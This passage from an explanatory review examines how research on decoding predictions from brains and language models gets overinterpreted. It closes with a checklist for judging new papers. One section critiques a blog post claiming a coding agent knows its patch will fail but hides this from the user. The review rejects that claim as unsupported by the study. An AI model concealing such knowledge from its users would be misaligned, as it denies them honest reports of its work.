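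Schönmann and colleagues accept that the brain may predict words, and they point to other evidence that it does. They propose that brain activity should count as evidence of prediction only if it contains more information about the next word than the sound does. A brain that predicts words could fail this test, because brain recordings are much noisier than audio.

Goldstein's team does not appear to have published a reply. Schönmann and colleagues set out to explain two other effects, but relations between words might also explain the team's result on wrong guesses. GPT-2 guesses "ocean" from the words before it, so "ocean" may be more closely related to "deep" than "rainforest" is. The vector for "ocean" could then predict the brain's response to "deep" better than the vector for "rainforest" could, even if the listener guessed nothing.

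A reviewer asked Schönmann and colleagues whether learning which words go together isn't already prediction. Schönmann and colleagues answered that a system can carry these relations passively, as a sound recording does, without anticipating anything. Breadcrumbs in a language model can also carry information about later words passively.

### Applying the same mapping earlier

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, investigated what the early signal contains. They removed the influence of the eight previous words from each vector, and the signal remained. They then took the regression fitted about 300 milliseconds after a word began and applied it to earlier activity, much as one could apply a *k* = 0 probe to later labels. It worked only in a narrow window just before the word. Most of the early signal evidently differed in form from the brain's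 response to the word itself.

They also added the next word's vector to a regression that already used the current word's vector. This did not improve the prediction of brain activity until people heard the next word. Adding the previous word's vector did help, even after the current word had begun. An earlier abstract from the same team had reported predictive signatures in MEG, so they too revised their interpretation.

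A reviewer of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* objected that a regression fitted to heard words would miss a prediction if the brain represents an expected word differently from a heard one. The researchers agreed to say more clearly that this test rules out only early activation of the same neural code. They argued that the regression with the next word's vector doesn't have this limitation, because it could have detected a prediction in any form linearly related to the vector.

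In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on the reanalysis by Schönmann and colleagues, Antonello (2026) recommends supplementing such correlations with causal experiments. These are much easier in a language model, where researchers can change a hidden state and rerun the model.

### How a claim hardens in retelling

A 2026 blog post for users of Codex CLI, a command-line coding agent, soon turned the coding-agent study's careful statement into a much stronger one. The post, which shares the study's title, *Latent Programming Horizons*, opens with an agent that spends forty steps on a bug. It says that around step twelve "the model already knows the patch will break" but "does not tell you".

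Even on the benchmark where Laguna's probe did better, at 25 steps it would put the passing and failing states in the wrong order in about 35 of every 100 pairs. The researchers also trained the classifier that made the forecast on thousands of labelled outcomes, which the agent doesn't have. The study gives no evidence that the agent was sure its patch would fail, or that it was hiding this.

The post reports most of the study's figures correctly and acknowledges that users can't yet attach such a probe to their own agents. But it describes the model as in effect "simulating the trajectory's end state", which no experiment in the study tested. It also cites the 25-step horizon to support a limit on how many tokens an agent may use, but the fact that a probe's forecasts become less accurate with distance is no reason to think a long run will fail. Finally, it attributes Di Cicco's study to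 Silva's group, then counts the two studies as evidence from two independent groups.

Some of the stronger language comes from the original paper. Silva and colleagues say the agents have "an idea of the shape" of programs they have not yet written. Their warning that decodable information does not necessarily cause the agents' behavior comes near the end, where fewer readers will see it.

By 2024 Jin and Rinard had narrowed their claim to program semantics, but the MIT News headline about their work that August described language models developing their own understanding of reality. In the article, Rinard said it was still an open question whether the model uses its internal representation to solve the task, and that the experiments weren't designed to answer it.

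### How much should one read into these cases?

We can't infer from these cases how often first interpretations are wrong, because this section includes only those that someone later revised or challenged. Studies that replicate without trouble also attract less attention. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on future-outcome probes have held up.

Some revisions have favored planning. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes but found evidence that it planned them. Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in a small GPT-2 model but more in larger models. The largest Gemma was the only open model found to rely on the line break for its rhymes. A negative result from a small or old model may therefore be as open to revision as a positive one.

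The measurements have also held up better than the interpretations. Two teams used a different recording method and reproduced the brain signal that Goldstein and colleagues had found. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could test for task difficulty because Silva and colleagues had released their runs. A first paper can be useful even if its explanation is wrong, especially if others can reuse its data.

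### What to check in a new paper

A reader can find most of these problems without repeating any experiments.

- **The reference score.** Look for the score from carrying the present label forward. If the paper gives only chance or shuffled labels, look for how often the label changes over the horizon. If it rarely changes, a high score means little.
- **The pairs behind the score.** Check whether the paper compares successes and failures on the same task. Splitting the data by task does not do this, and a probe that reads only the prompt can't pass this check.
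- **What the text gives away.** Try to predict the target from the prompt and everything written up to the moment of reading. The best papers train a separate text model to do this on the same examples.
- **A system that cannot plan.** A sound recording served this purpose for brain data. For a language model, it could be an untrained network or a simple count of words. If the same method finds "planning" there too, it is detecting something else.
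- **The number of independent cases.** Millions of hidden states may come from a few hundred tasks, and a striking percentage may come from five prompts. Check also whether the result holds in models from more than one developer.
- **The verb in the title.** "Encodes" needs only a successful probe. "Plans" needs an experiment in which changing the represented future changes what the model does beforehand. The limitations section often makes clear which of these the researchers tested.
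- **The version.** Preprints change, sometimes a lot. Compare the latest abstract with the first one, and check a news story or blog post against the paper before repeating its wording.
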